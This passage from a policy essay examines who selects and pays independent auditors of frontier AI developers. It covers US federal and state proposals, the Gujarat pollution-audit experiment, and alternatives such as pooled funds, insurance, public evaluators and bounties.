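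The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, has two levels of audit. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says a "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed IVO of its choice. The term covers developers that earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over the preceding three years. The IVO would examine the company's operations and records and judge whether its safety framework, governance and safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Every six months it would send its findings to the developer and to an official in the Department of Commerce at the same time.

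A "large" developer would face a lighter check. The bill puts a company in this category if, over those three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on development. The developer would hire an auditor, not necessarily a licensed IVO, to certify that it follows its own framework. It could comply fully with a framework that promised little, much as a product could pass a Common Criteria evaluation at a high level against weak requirements in the vendor's own security target.

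The House referred the bill to two committees. King writes that it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would mostly let states regulate how people deploy and use AI.

Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Transparency Coalition reports that Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits and sets rules on access, record retention and publication. According to the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend legislation on licensing IVOs.

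The governor approved an amended version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) both give this date and chapter. AI Frontiers, however, says the bill failed. It describes a version that would have let developers earn a shield from liability by meeting a private organisation's standards. A later draft, which the California Assembly analysed, relied on a new state commission. Legislators dropped both the liability shield and the commission before passing the bill.

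The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor record-keeping. Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or sell an AI system. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

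| Scheme | Who selects the IVO | Who pays | Who approves IVOs | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer | Typically the developer | Department of Commerce | Goes to the developer and the department |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | State consumer-protection department | Helps the developer in court, without full protection |
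| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an audit | The assessed company may pay | Government Operations Agency | A court may consider it, but it does not settle the case |

California allows an IVO to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but an IVO can still lose future work by reporting a bad result. Suppose, with invented figures, that an IVO charges $1 million per assessment and expects to do ten for one company over five years. If a harsh first report loses it the client, it keeps the first $1 million but loses the $9 million it expected from the other nine.

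The provisions on court cases recreate the problem of Bob's bank. A company in Connecticut or California can't use an audit to end a lawsuit automatically, but it can offer the audit as evidence that it took care. It may therefore value the auditor's signature even if the audit finds little. California tries to limit this by requiring the agency to state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

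### How licensed IVOs differ from CLEFs

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would resemble a CLEF, the private laboratory that evaluated products under Britain's Common Criteria scheme. In both schemes, the government licenses the evaluator and can revoke its licence, and the company under assessment chooses and pays the evaluator. Supporters of IVOs still expect a better result. They think government should set the safety outcomes and let IVOs compete over how to measure them, because IVOs understand the technology better than legislators and can change their methods faster. King traces this idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

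King also expects competition to reward good work. He writes that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Anderson drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same observation. Developers have good reason to avoid an incompetent IVO, but a slow, expensive one may just be thorough. Competition would favour rigour only if someone other than the developer rewarded it.

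King answers that Commerce could revoke an IVO's licence for biased or shoddy work. Britain could also withdraw a CLEF's licence, and the Common Criteria supplied a public standard, so neither revocable licences nor a public standard is enough by itself. Commerce would also receive regular reports, so it could compare IVOs' findings every six months and investigate an IVO whose clients had an unusual number of accidents. By contrast, the licensed laboratory's report on the card terminals never went through government certification. An IVO would also examine how a company works in practice, whereas Common Criteria laboratories evaluated a product's design and did not check how people installed or ran it.

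A single federal licensing body would also avoid the diplomatic pressure that made countries reluctant to criticise one another's laboratories. But an IVO might depend more on each client than a CLEF did. Common Criteria laboratories served a market with well over a thousand certified products, while only a handful of developers are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a full IVO assessment. If five developers each retained a different IVO, an IVO that lost its client would lose all its income from these assessments.

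A small market would also make it harder to revoke licences. Connecticut may approve no more than five IVOs, and under the FRONTIER Act a very large developer would have to retain one at all times. If an IVO lost its licence, its clients could have to find a replacement with the right staff, security and knowledge of their systems. Commerce would also have to admit that it had licensed the wrong firm, much as Britain would have had to over the tachograph. Commerce would have a stronger case than Britain did if it could test some of the IVO's findings itself. King wants Congress to expand the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops methods for evaluating advanced models, though he would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

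## Ways to have someone else choose or pay

Pollution control in western India provides the best direct test of whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

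Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, with some formal safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements.

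The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a new system, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

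Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining.

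The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closures or power cuts in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was below half. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

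The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money without doing better audits. There is some weaker evidence on the separate parts. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

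Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed cost, so it can't bargain over the fee. The regulator apparently thought plants could still pay for audits as long as they didn't choose the auditor.

The method would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, but repeating an assessment of an AI developer's safeguards could take months, and the model might have changed by then. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and random assignment would help less in a market with three or four qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend a lot of time learning about its client, as AI auditors probably must.

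### The options for AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered several ways to fund AI audits and recommended none of them, because evidence on how they perform is limited. They did want progress by the end of the year towards an alternative to payment by developers. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) chose a compulsory pooled fund. Its four authors all belong to an AI evaluation foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger market for evaluations.

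| Option | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the chooser could lose from a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through a levy | Reputation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Claims, up to the policy limit |
| Public evaluators | The government | Usually taxpayers | Public confidence |
| Bounties | Reviewers volunteer | Whoever offers the reward | Depends on the sponsor |
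| Disclosure and rotation | The developer | The developer | Reputation and any legal liability |

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the proposal's spending range of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that would be $9.5 million to $50 million.

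Spending has since grown a great deal. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. A 0.05% levy on AI spending would raise at most $360 million to $370 million from these four companies, because the figures also include capital spending unrelated to AI. A levy on capital spending would largely miss developers that rent computing power instead of building data centres. The fund might have to charge them a share of their computing costs or revenue.

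Even the smallest of these sums would pay for several audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest assurance level might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. The two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. A contribution of $9.5 million could buy about nine audits at $1 million each. Finding people to do them would be harder, because organizations that specialize in evaluating frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

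With a fund, the developer no longer chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator no longer needs that developer's business, so two of Anderson's premises no longer hold. An evaluator could give a developer an unfavourable report and still receive its next assignment. But the fund's administrator would not bear the losses from a poor audit and might become complacent. It could also favour evaluators it already knew, and evaluators would have few other customers to turn to.

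Another problem with a voluntary fund is that companies can stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes developers pay in advance into a fund that neither developers nor evaluators help govern. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

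Under this proposal, evaluators would bid by submitting a detailed plan for the work. The administrator would first check their expertise and security, then compare costs only among the bids that passed. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve could pay for rechecks like Gujarat's.

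Changing who pays would not by itself give evaluators access to private records, as METR's position shows. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents. These rules seem at least as important as the fund.

### Compulsory insurance

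AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then have the same reason to test as the fire insurers behind Underwriters' Laboratories, and it could hire the assessor itself. Koivula and Tlaie describe an even older precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices.

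Insurance addresses more of Anderson's argument than a fund does, because the insurer chooses the evaluator and also loses money if the evaluation is wrong. However, developers could shop for lenient insurers instead of lenient auditors, since an insurer that skipped inspections could charge lower premiums. If claims came in every year, the insurer would soon find that its premiums were too low, but if disasters were rare, it could underprice the risk for a decade before anyone noticed.

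The insurer's liability is also limited, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the insurer pays at most $5 billion, its expected loss is only $5 million a year. An audit that halved the risk would save society an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million. If the audit cost $3 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to buy it.

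Nobody knows the real probability, either. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the fair premium for the same $5 billion policy ranges from $50 million down to $500,000. Insurers can price house fires from long records of claims, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

The insurance market for more ordinary AI risks is not encouraging. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most insurers have decided, at least for now, that they can't insure AI liability, and many are adding exclusions to their policies. It attributes this to a lack of independent evaluations, without which underwriters can't measure the risk. Insurers may therefore need good AI evaluators before they can create an incentive to hire them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that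 insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed ways to verify their customers' security.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whose author has an address at an AI insurance company, is more hopeful about insuring catastrophic risks. It argues that insurers can be especially useful where ordinary market pressure is weak and people misjudge the danger, but that insurance for AI would need help from policy. One option it describes is a requirement to insure specifically against catastrophes, meant to encourage a specialist insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The rule would bar developers from relying solely on captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Otherwise a developer could again choose its own examiner.

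Trout (2024) would replace private insurers with government cover for AI disasters. Developers above a certain threshold would have to take part and pay according to their risk. A government can pay much larger claims than an insurer, although Trout concedes that it couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. The government would still need someone to assess each developer's risk. Insurance looks most useful for serious accidents that the insurer can still afford to cover, and less useful for the disasters that most worry supporters of AI audits.

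### Public evaluators

A government can also employ evaluators itself. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has substantially less. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

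Public evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and a developer can't replace them with more lenient ones. But they may be too slow. The NSA's Orange Book evaluations often took years, while Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading AI companies. Evaluators based inside a company could keep up better because they could follow a model through training instead of starting when it was finished.

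Government evaluators working inside an AI company would spend their days among the people whose work they were judging. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to host independent evaluators with access similar to employees', and Kalkar and colleagues worry that this will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal. Government evaluators would have a stronger position than these if the law guaranteed their access and the government controlled publication, though they might still hope to work for the company later.

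Government pay limits could also make it hard for a body that licenses evaluators to compete with AI companies for expert staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect this body from salary caps, budget restrictions and changes of political direction, possibly by keeping it outside government.

Political pressure is harder to avoid when the government evaluates AI models. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may rely on their models itself. If Anderson's account of the health service's encryption trials is right, an evaluator can distort its findings to suit a government agency without any vendor asking it to. Public evaluators therefore need protection from ministers as well as developers, such as a right to publish their findings.

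A government with few experts could let private evaluators do most of the work and recheck a random sample of it, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If six developers each underwent two audits a year, rechecking a third of the audits would mean four repeat audits, and every evaluator would know that any of its reports might be rechecked. Careless work would be easier to detect, though the government would still have to be willing to act against an evaluator it had licensed.

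### Paying for faults

Bounties, like the bonuses NASA paid for bugs, give reviewers a direct reason to find problems. If anyone may look for faults, the developer's choice of official evaluator matters less. When someone collects a bounty, the public also learns that the evaluator missed something.

Kalkar and colleagues reject paying IVOs more for finding more failures, because they want evaluators to have no stake in either result. Paying per failure can also reward minor findings more than serious ones. If a scheme paid $10,000 per failure, a reviewer who submitted twenty slightly different ways of getting a model to insult someone would earn $200,000, while one who spent six months finding a single dangerous flaw would earn $10,000. The scheme could pay more for serious failures, but then somebody would have to judge how serious each one is, and the developer would want a say.

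The bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding auditors for matching a second measurement rather than for finding more polluters. AI evaluators often have no second measurement to match, although two teams could sometimes run the same test on the same model.

A bounty also can't show that a model is safe. If nobody claims the reward, the model may be safe, or the reward may be too small to attract skilled testers. Outsiders usually can't test unreleased models or inspect internal records. Brundage and colleagues note that even with public models, some security research breaks companies' terms of use, so researchers need legal protection.

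Bounties therefore seem better as a check on evaluators than as a way to pay them. The official evaluator could get a flat fee, and outsiders could get rewards for finding serious faults it missed. Whoever selected or licensed the evaluator should pay at least part of the cost, as Drimer and colleagues proposed for certified products.

### Leaving the developer to pay

The mildest reforms let developers keep choosing and paying their auditors but try to limit the influence this gives them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid depending heavily on any one client and keep audits separate from consulting. People moving between auditors and developers would have to observe a cooling-off period. Koivula and Tlaie would also make an assessor give up a client after a set time.

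Gujarat's old system rotated auditors by limiting how long a firm could serve a plant, but false reports were still common. An auditor that must soon leave a client has less to lose from one harsh report, but it can still win new clients by being known as lenient. Rotation would probably work better if someone other than the client chose the replacement.

Credit ratings show a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Kalkar and colleagues write, a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is better evidence about the effect of payment than Anderson's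 cases, because it compares judgements of the same companies, though the two agencies may have differed in other ways.

Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client are hard to meet in a small market. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15% and at least eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

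Strict rules on personal conflicts could also exclude many of the people best able to do the audits, since many AI experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who had no such tie.
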